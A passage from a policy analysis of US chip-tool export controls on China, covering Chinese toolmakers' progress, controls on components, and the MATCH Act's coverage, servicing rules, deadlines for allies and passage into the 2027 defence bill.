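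If the report is right, a ban on new DUV sales would not limit CXMT's growth until about September 2029, too late to affect the high-bandwidth memory that Huawei needs in 2027. Restrictions on etching, deposition and inspection tools could have an effect sooner, unless CXMT has stockpiled those as well or can buy them from Chinese companies.

### What Chinese toolmakers can replace

Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market rose from 6 percent in 2020 to 14 percent in 2023, when they had 3.2 percent of the world market. Their progress has been very uneven.

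| Type of tool | Chinese supply in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| EUV lithography | A prototype that has not made any chips |
| DUV immersion lithography | About 5 machines planned for 2026 and 20 for 2027 |
| Etching and deposition | Substantial commercial sales |
| Advanced inspection and measurement | Still dominated by foreign companies as of late 2025 |

Chinese toolmakers are strongest in etching and deposition. Naura and AMEC, two of the country's leading toolmakers, compete in these areas, as does SiCarrier, whose products include machines that deposit films one atomic layer at a time. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* reports that Chinese companies now outsell KLA in etching and deposition. KLA mainly makes inspection equipment, so this shows how large the Chinese businesses have become, but not whether their tools match those of Lam or Applied Materials.

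Lithography is much further behind. China began low-volume production of immersion machines in 2026, while ASML makes about 130 a year. China's target of 20 in 2027 is less than a quarter of the number it bought from ASML in 2024. Reports disagree about who makes the Chinese machines. Liberty Times names Yuliangsheng, a company spun out of SiCarrier, while a single Reuters source named Aishengna, a state-owned group founded in 2023. Both could be partly right, because Aishengna is thought to have absorbed engineers from Yuliangsheng and from Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), according to Tom's Hardware's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*. SMEE announced its own 28-nanometre immersion machine in 2023.

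Immersion lithography requires a light-sensitive coating as well as a machine, and the same article notes that Chinese suppliers hold less than 1 percent of the market for that coating. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* argues that China's 7-nanometre chips came from stockpiled ASML machines rather than domestic breakthroughs. The start of production in 2026 has made part of that sceptical case outdated, but Chinese factories still prefer ASML's machines, according to the Financial Times.

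Forecasts of when China will catch up are not very reliable. ASML's chief executive suggested in 2024 that the country was 10 to 15 years behind. The AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* found few rigorous public forecasts, and noted that a 2021 survey was vaguely worded and asked only seven experts.

### Whether bans speed up substitution

Many opponents of wider controls think such controls would give Chinese toolmakers the customers they need. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* makes this connection. Fuller similarly suggests, in discussing SMIC, that Chinese chipmakers may lose interest in local tools while American ones are easy to buy.

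The House committee replied that Beijing was already doing everything it could. In 2015, years before the broad controls, a Chinese government roadmap set targets of making immersion lithography machines by 2025 and EUV machines by 2030. Beijing's third national chip fund has since added more than $47 billion, and the committee doubted that China's toolmakers could absorb much more state money. This is a good answer to the claim that controls created China's ambition, but the toolmakers also lack customers. A ban would give them customers, which the state finds harder to supply by decree than money.

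The committee also argued that a ban should be broad. Under narrow controls, Chinese toolmakers can replace one restricted tool at a time, while their customers keep production high by using foreign machines for everything else. A broad ban would force China to replace every type of tool at once. Because a factory cannot operate if even one step is missing, it might stop expanding altogether, leaving Chinese toolmakers with fewer customers.

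The lithography stockpile undermines this argument for the next few years. A factory with ASML machines in reserve could pair them with Chinese etching and deposition tools, so a broad ban would shift orders for those tools to Naura and AMEC. The argument is stronger for inspection tools, which foreign companies dominate, and it would become stronger for lithography once the stockpile ran out.

This suggests that controls should vary by tool. A ban on advanced inspection equipment would be hard for China to get around, while a ban on common etching tools would mostly help Lam's Chinese competitors. The committee accepted part of this reasoning and would let BIS license 300-millimetre tools when a Chinese company already makes a comparable product in substantial quantities. That exception would cover more tools as Chinese toolmakers improved, and BIS would have to keep judging how good their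 products were.

### Cutting off the parts

Another approach is to stop Chinese companies from building replacement tools. Toolmakers often buy half or more of their components from other firms. These include vacuum pumps, radio-frequency power supplies, precision stages and lenses, and one missing part can hold up an entire machine. ASML has only one supplier of lenses and mirrors, the German company Zeiss, and has told investors that it would effectively have to stop doing business if it lost Zeiss for a prolonged period.

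BIS has already put most Chinese toolmakers, including SiCarrier, on the Entity List, but McGuire thought this was not enough because Japanese and other allied suppliers were still largely free to sell them parts. Japan and the United States are the two biggest sources of these parts, and engineers often design tools to accept components from competing vendors. He therefore wanted BIS to apply footnote 5 to every Chinese toolmaker, including Naura, AMEC and SMEE, and to suspend the exemption for allies until they adopted matching controls. The House committee made a similar proposal for toolmakers already on the Entity List, and wanted BIS to update its list of critical components every year with advice from the industry.

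The new Chinese immersion machine shows the promise and limits of this approach. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that the machine uses Zeiss lenses, although Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. China evidently still needs foreign optics for its leading machine, but somebody obtained them despite Zeiss's policy. The supply may be small and hard to replenish, which would make it difficult to go from five machines to 20.

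Chinese companies can also salvage parts. An industry executive quoted in *China Loads Up On US Chip Tools Via Southeast Asia* said factories were taking consumable parts from one machine to repair others. This can keep a production line running for a while, but it uses up the stockpile and is a poor way to supply a company that wants to build many new machines.

Huawei is trying to organise a domestic supply of parts. According to the Financial Times, it is funding lithography suppliers and helping them to place their machines in Chinese factories, including SMIC's. American Affairs counts about 30 organisations working on advanced lithography within Huawei's wider network. SiCarrier, with which Huawei denies any affiliation, is looking for capital. The House committee wrote that SiCarrier had raised $2.8 billion for a quarter of one subsidiary, which would value the subsidiary at $11.2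 billion, but according to the Reuters headline the committee cited, SiCarrier was still seeking the money.

One clear advantage of controlling components rather than banning finished tools is that Chinese factories making ordinary chips could keep buying from Applied Materials and Lam. American companies would keep most of their revenue while Chinese toolmakers struggled to build alternatives. The committee wanted to restrict both components and tools, which would limit Chinese chip production more but give up that revenue. Restricting only components would barely reduce SMIC's or CXMT's output in the short term, because both could still use the foreign machines they own and buy others that the rules allow.

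## The MATCH Act: naming firms in law

BIS can relax most of its controls without asking Congress. In April 2026 a bipartisan group of lawmakers proposed to end that freedom for controls on China's main chipmakers and the tools they most need. Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Washington Republican, introduced the House bill, the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), or MATCH Act, on 2 April. Senator Pete Ricketts introduced the Senate version, the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), on 13 April. The bill would also restrict repairs to machines already in Chinese factories and give the Netherlands, Japan and other suppliers a deadline to adopt the same controls. Its sponsors soon softened it, and on 8 December it appeared in the text of the annual defence bill.

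### What makes a factory a "covered facility"

Under the introduced House bill, any site in China that produces advanced-node chips is a covered facility, unless it existed before the bill became law and still belongs to a foreign company. A site can also be covered because of its connections, whatever it makes. The companies that count for this purpose are:

- SMIC, CXMT and YMTC, which the bill brings in by referring to section 5949, the federal purchasing ban;
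- Huawei and Hua Hong, by name;
- every Chinese company that makes or develops chipmaking tools;
- the subsidiaries, affiliates, successors and business partners of all these firms.

A site is connected to one of these companies if the company owns or controls it, once owned or controlled it, or directs what it manufactures. A business partner is any firm with a joint venture, a research agreement, a technology-transfer deal or a "similar type of arrangement". A contract would be enough to cover a firm under this clause, whereas the Affiliates Rule covers a company only if listed firms own at least half of it.

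Read literally, the clause covers much more than chip factories. It would include a plant that assembles phones for Huawei, and any site transferred when Huawei sold Honor in 2020. It could also cover the factories of a European chipmaker that has a research agreement with Hua Hong, because this part of the definition isn't limited to China and has no exemption for foreign owners. The House version's partner clause mistakenly refers to a list in paragraph 10 of the definitions, when the list is in paragraph 8. The Senate version corrects this.

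Covered facilities would face "comprehensive" US restrictions, a term the bill doesn't define. If allies did not act, BIS would also have to prohibit exports from their countries to these facilities of anything subject to US law. That includes foreign products with any amount of American content, or with a chip made using US technology or equipment. Footnote 5 already works this way for some chipmaking tools, but the bill would cover every kind of product going to these facilities.

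### How Huawei and Hua Hong dropped out

Accounts differ on which firms the bill still names. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* reports that all five chip companies remained after the sponsors circulated a revised draft on 16 April. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, published after the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill, lists only SMIC, CXMT and YMTC.

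The bill's text supports ChinaTalk's account. On 20 April Baumgartner offered a complete replacement, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), which does not mention Huawei or Hua Hong. Tom's Hardware, writing four days earlier, may have described the previous draft correctly.

The replacement also removed the partner clause. It still covered Chinese toolmakers and any site that makes advanced-node chips, with the same exemption for existing foreign-owned factories. SMIC, CXMT and YMTC would be covered only if US end-user or end-use controls restricted them on 1 January 2026. SMIC and YMTC clearly meet that condition because they were on the Entity List. CXMT was not, but the end-use control applied to its advanced DRAM. The replacement text cites the Foundry Due Diligence Rule of January 2025 as an example of such controls. That rule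 also tightened the definition of advanced DRAM, so the reference was probably meant to remove doubt about CXMT.

The cut-off date also creates doubt about which subsidiaries are covered. The Affiliates Rule was under suspension on 1 January 2026, so a SMIC subsidiary that BIS had not listed and that made only older chips faced no restriction of its own that day. Section 5949 includes subsidiaries, but a lawyer could argue that each one must separately have been under US controls.

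| | House bill, 2 April | Senate bill, 13 April | House replacement, 20 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMIC, CXMT, YMTC | Covered | Covered | Covered if under US controls on 1 January 2026 |
| Huawei, Hua Hong | Named | Named | Not named |
| Business partners | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Exports to covered sites | Policy of denial | Policy of denial | Presumption of denial |
| Servicing at covered sites | Licence, with a policy of denial | Licence, with a policy of denial | Licence, with no clear policy of denial |
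| Deadline for allies | 150 days | 150 days | 240 days |
| Possible extension | 90 days | 90 days | 60 days |
| Expiry | Five years | None | Five years |

ChinaTalk calls the House and Senate bills identical in substance, but the Senate version is permanent. It also requires officials to certify, separately for each country, that they have exhausted diplomacy before extending US controls to that country.

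The committee amended the replacement further on 22 April and approved it by 36 votes to 8, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50. In June Baumgartner drafted *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which would add the measure to the House defence bill. It uses the same definition of a facility as the April replacement and again leaves out Huawei and Hua Hong.

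### Two factories under the two definitions

SMIC's Tianjin factory used 200-millimetre wafers in 2020. The factory's current Entity List terms allow some case-by-case review and do not include footnote 5. Both House texts would cover the factory because it belongs to SMIC, and American suppliers would lose most of their chance of getting a licence to sell to it. The factory can currently buy a spare part containing a chip from Malaysia freely, but under either text that part would come under US control unless Malaysia adopted matching controls.

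The bill would therefore remove most of the distinctions BIS has drawn between SMIC's factories. Moving a tool or a half-finished wafer from one SMIC building to another would no longer get around the rules, because the same terms would apply to both. The bill would also hurt SMIC's production of older chips for cars and appliances.

The two texts would treat a Huawei partner very differently. SemiAnalysis found Pengjin High-Tech, a gallium nitride start-up, across the street from a listed factory. The introduced bill would cover Pengjin if it had a research agreement with Huawei, even without proof that tools had moved between the two sites. Officials would still need evidence of an agreement between two Chinese companies, which neither has a reason to publish. Under the replacement, officials would have to find that Pengjin was making advanced-node chips, and gallium nitride chips do not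 meet that definition.

Dropping the names did not loosen Huawei's existing controls, since its Entity List entry and footnote 1 would stay in place. But people who call Huawei under-restricted are mostly worried about the unlisted factories around it, which the bill addressed through the partner clause. The change helped Hua Hong more than Huawei, because Hua Hong isn't on the Entity List. The replacement would cover Hua Hong's Fab 6 once it was "engaged in the production" of advanced chips, but preparing to make them may not be enough.

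### The tools banned across China

The introduced bill would ban sales to nearly every factory in China of any tool that China does not make in high volume and at comparable quality. It names four kinds that must be on the list:

- all DUV immersion lithography machines;
- tools that etch or fill the vertical connections in stacked memory;
- cryogenic etching equipment, which cuts deep, narrow holes at very low temperatures;
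- machines that deposit cobalt, a metal used in some of a chip's wiring.

The ban would apply "regardless of overlay or other performance characteristics". This wording would close the gap that lets Chinese factories buy ASML's older NXT:1980i.

The Senate bill has a more exact test of when China can replace a foreign tool. Chinese companies must be able to meet 75 percent of demand from China and the other restricted countries. Their tool must also be good enough that an advanced chipmaker elsewhere would be as willing to buy it as the market leader's. If demand for immersion machines were 90 a year, the number China bought from ASML in 2024, Chinese companies would have to be able to make about 68 a year, and they plan to make 20 in 2027.

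The April replacement swapped the four named kinds of tool for references to entries in the US export rules. Tom's Hardware described DUV lithography as the only countrywide ban left in the earlier draft. The replacement is broader because it includes the main entries for advanced manufacturing and inspection equipment. Many of these tools already need a licence for China, so for them the main effect would be to stop BIS from easing the rules. The replacement also includes a lithography entry but sets aside one of its technical conditions. Judging by the introduced bill, that condition is probably the overlay limit. If so, the NXT:1980i would still be banned.

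The introduced bill had also listed, by presumption, a much wider group of less specialised tools. The replacement kept only lithography machines from that group, so American toolmakers could keep selling many ordinary etching and deposition tools to Chinese factories that are not covered facilities.

### Why servicing matters

ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at Chinese factories to calibrate machines, replace worn parts and do preventive maintenance. American companies cannot do this work at factories making advanced chips, but the Dutch and Japanese governments still allow it, even for machines they would no longer let ASML and Tokyo Electron sell. ChinaTalk considers the servicing clause the most important part of the bill because, unlike a ban on new machines, it affects equipment that China already owns.

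The definition of servicing includes remote support, software updates, training and maintenance advice, so a company that brought its engineers home and helped by video would still be servicing the tools. Some experts think the tools would stop working within a year without foreign support.

ChinaTalk doubts this, mainly because most of the engineers are Chinese. ASML and Tokyo Electron hire field engineers locally, and toolmakers also often use subcontractors. If the foreign companies left, Chinese factories could hire the same people at higher pay. Some specialised jobs need staff from the Netherlands or elsewhere, but ordinary maintenance would continue.

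Past withdrawals give some support to both sides. Fujian Jinhua's new factory halted when foreign engineers left, while the more established YMTC and CXMT survived the loss of their American engineers. But ASML and Tokyo Electron did not have to leave YMTC or CXMT, so the effect of every foreign toolmaker withdrawing from an experienced Chinese factory is still untested.

Spare parts may be harder to replace than people. For example, the laser in a DUV machine wears out, and new ones come from Cymer, which ASML owns, or from the Japanese company Gigaphoton. ChinaTalk thinks the bill leaves it unclear whether those two companies could keep delivering, though the text seems fairly clear. The bill as introduced would prohibit exports to covered facilities of any item that US law covers, and the replacement text includes lasers and DUV light sources among the parts that officials must consider.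 Enforcement is less certain, and ChinaTalk expects the administration to do the bare minimum.

China also has substitutes for some parts. Beijing RSLaser makes light sources, and unauthorised vendors copy other components from leaked designs. Factories can also take parts from their stockpiled lithography machines.

The replacement weakened the servicing ban itself. It requires a licence for servicing but drops the instruction to refuse one. It also calls for officials to certify every year that they review servicing licences "under the same standard". This phrase could mean the presumption of denial that applies to exports, or only that American and allied companies get equal treatment. An administration that wanted to approve routine repairs could choose the second reading.

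### The deadline for allies

Under the introduced bill, officials would have 60 days to list the covered tools and factories. They would start talks with allied governments at once and brief Congress after 90 days. By day 150 they would have to certify that every allied supplier country had adopted matching controls, or tell Congress which had not. BIS would then claim jurisdiction over tools from the countries that had not, either directly or by forbidding the use of American components in machines bound for China.

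The introduced bill let officials extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if an ally was taking "concrete, verifiable steps" towards its own controls. The replacement sets a deadline of 240 days and allows a 60-day extension. Even without that extension, its deadline is as long as the introduced bill's with the full 90 days added.

A longer deadline gives allies more time to change their laws and Chinese companies more time to buy machines. At the 2024 rate of 90 immersion machines a year, China could take delivery of about 37 in 150 days, 59 in 240 days and 74 in 300, though ASML may not be able to deliver that many at short notice. Officials would have to report what they had done to prevent stockpiling in order to extend the deadline, but they have no such duty during the first 240 days.

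If an ally later adopted matching controls, officials could lift the American controls on goods from that country. They would have to restore those controls within 60 days of finding that the ally had materially weakened its rules. The replacement adds that lax licensing counts as weakening, since a government can keep a strict rule and still approve nearly every application.

One clause in the replacement could undermine the rest. It states that nothing in the bill directs officials to adopt unilateral controls when allied controls don't have the same practical effect. American toolmakers would therefore not have to stop selling while their competitors continued. But if the Netherlands refused to cooperate and Washington struggled to enforce its rules against ASML, an administration that disliked the bill could argue that it need not restrict American companies either.

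### What allies and Beijing stand to lose

The sponsors present the bill as a matter of fairness. John Moolenaar, a co-sponsor, said it would "create a level playing field for U.S. and allied toolmakers", according to Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar, Huizenga offer bill to protect America’s chip making leadership*. FDD Action, which campaigns for the bill, describes it as closing an "allied gap" in its endorsement, *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026).

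The House inquiry's figures on sales to restricted companies support the complaint. Servicing, which ChinaTalk estimates at up to a quarter of a toolmaker's income, adds to the difference. But fairness alone does not justify tighter controls, because Washington could also treat toolmakers equally by letting American companies service the same machines. The case for extending the ban depends on whether it would slow China's chipmaking.

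The Dutch and Japanese governments had not commented publicly on the bill when Tom's Hardware reported on it in April. Both tightened their controls in 2023 and 2024 under American pressure, but neither went as far as the MATCH Act would. Their main objection to American jurisdiction is presumably that Washington would decide whether a Dutch company may ship a Dutch machine to a Chinese customer, on the grounds that the machine contains American technology.

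ChinaTalk compares this to 1982, when the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told the companies to resume work, and Reagan withdrew the order a few months later. ChinaTalk expects a milder reaction this time because the talks have lasted for years. It also argues that the Dutch and Japanese governments have tacitly accepted American jurisdiction when smugglers move banned tools through other countries. That is a much smaller concession than accepting the MATCH Act, because it helps the two governments enforce their own rules, which the Act would override.

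ASML would nevertheless find it hard to defy Washington as the European companies did in 1982. It relies on American technology, and removing the American parts from its machines might not be enough to escape US controls, which can apply to a machine because of a single chip inside it. The penalties could include fines, seizure of assets and loss of access to American technology. Penalizing ASML would also hurt the American and Taiwanese chipmakers that depend on its machines, so the threat may be more credible over a single shipment than in a long dispute.

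Within the European Union, the dispute could extend beyond the Netherlands. An "allied supplier" is any friendly country that makes covered equipment, and the definition of equipment includes components. The replacement specifically names optics as something for officials to consider, so Germany could face the same deadline because of Zeiss. EU members issue their own export licences, so Washington might have to reach agreement with each government separately.

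South Korean toolmakers could face US controls if they supplied covered factories, but the country's chipmakers benefit from the exemption for foreign-owned plants. Samsung and SK Hynix, which both make memory in China, could keep buying tools for plants that existed when the bill became law, provided the plants remained foreign-owned. A new plant would not be exempt under the House texts. The bill also doesn't specify whether a new building at an existing site counts as part of the old plant, which matters because memory makers have to keep upgrading.

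The exemption avoids cutting the output of companies that compete with CXMT and YMTC. It also gives Samsung and SK Hynix a strong reason not to sell their Chinese plants, because a Chinese buyer would lose access to the banned tools.

In July, after lawmakers moved to add the MATCH Act and two bills on AI chips to the defence bill, Beijing called the measures a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). That argument is somewhat persuasive for SMIC's older chips. It is weaker for the ban on immersion machines, because factories could keep using the machines they already own.

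### Progress in the defence bill

Congress passes a defence bill every year, so adding a measure to it is often easier than passing the measure alone. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text on 8 December, after the House had passed its own version on 22 July. The House calls the negotiated text the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). On release, it still needed votes in both chambers and the president's signature. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) reported in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the House could vote as soon as that week.

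The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) attributes lawmakers' sudden interest in new export controls to bipartisan criticism of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and questions about whether the company's leaders had complied with export law. Huang told Congress that he had not shared sensitive information. The interest had little to do with chipmaking tools, but the MATCH Act also gained momentum because it was part of the same package.

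Chris McGuire told Reuters that the version in the defence bill was softer than the original but would still ban exports to China of several advanced tools that use American technology and that companies may now sell there. His description suggests that the threat to extend US controls to allied toolmakers survived. Shepardson and Freifeld do not say which Chinese firms the final version covers, but Huawei and Hua Hong had been missing from the House drafts since April.

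### Statute or agency discretion

The best argument for putting these controls into law is that an administration could not trade them away, as critics say happened with new listings during the truce with China. The MATCH Act would require officials to publish rules by a fixed date and report to Congress every year. According to Tom's Hardware, the bill as introduced would also cover new subsidiaries and joint ventures without a separate decision by BIS.

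ChinaTalk also thinks the act would help American negotiators. If Beijing asked for looser controls on tools, they could answer that only Congress can change them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said he finds it "very useful" to refer Chinese officials to Congress. ChinaTalk cites the Jackson-Vanik amendment of 1974, which limited trade with the Soviet Union, as a case where Congress acted against a president's wishes and caused little backlash. This is a poor example, because Moscow responded in January 1975 by rejecting its trade agreement with the United States. Beijing could likewise punish American companies, or restrict rare earths again, even if it accepted that Trump could not loosen the controls himself.

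Under the House texts, a law signed in December 2026 would expire in December 2031, so the controls would also be less permanent than ChinaTalk suggests in calling them almost immutable. Until then, officials would still decide which factories make advanced chips, which tools China can match and how to treat each licence application. The replacement does limit this freedom by fixing the definition of an advanced-node chip as it stood on 1 January 2026, so BIS could not release a factory from the law by loosening the definition.

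The replacement also requires officials to explain why they left certain tools and factories off their lists, and to certify that the government has no contrary information. That would make it harder to ignore evidence about a plant like Fab 6. The June amendment weakens this check by letting officials keep many of the reports and certifications confidential.

Naming a firm in law makes mistakes harder to correct. A company can ask BIS to remove it from the Entity List, but if a statute names it, it has to persuade Congress to change the law or wait for the law to expire. The bill also keeps existing limits on court review of export controls, so CXMT would have less room to sue than it has had over the Pentagon's list. BIS also couldn't easily relax the terms for CXMT's ordinary memory during a shortage, even if it judged the risk to be low.

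Names in a law can also go out of date. Huawei's partners can set up new companies faster than Congress can pass amendments, which is why the bill as introduced needed such a broad partner clause. The statute would set a minimum, since BIS would keep its power to list more firms. New restrictions on firms the statute missed would still depend on BIS.

Congress could also deal with delay by letting the State, Defense and Energy departments propose export rules themselves. In April, the committee voted 25 to 19 for a bill that would do this (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The bill could get around a reluctant Commerce Department without fixing any company's status in law. It would do much less if the reluctance came from the White House, because all four departments answer to the president.

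The April changes moved the bill away from naming companies and towards describing what a factory does. This makes the bill fairer to firms that only make older chips, and lets it cover companies that don't exist yet. But BIS and the State Department would be mainly responsible for establishing what each factory makes. For Hua Hong and Huawei's partners, the amended bill gives these agencies back much of the discretion that the introduced bill would have removed. SMIC and YMTC would find it hardest to avoid coverage, because theirs depends mainly on restrictions that were already in force on 1 January 2026.
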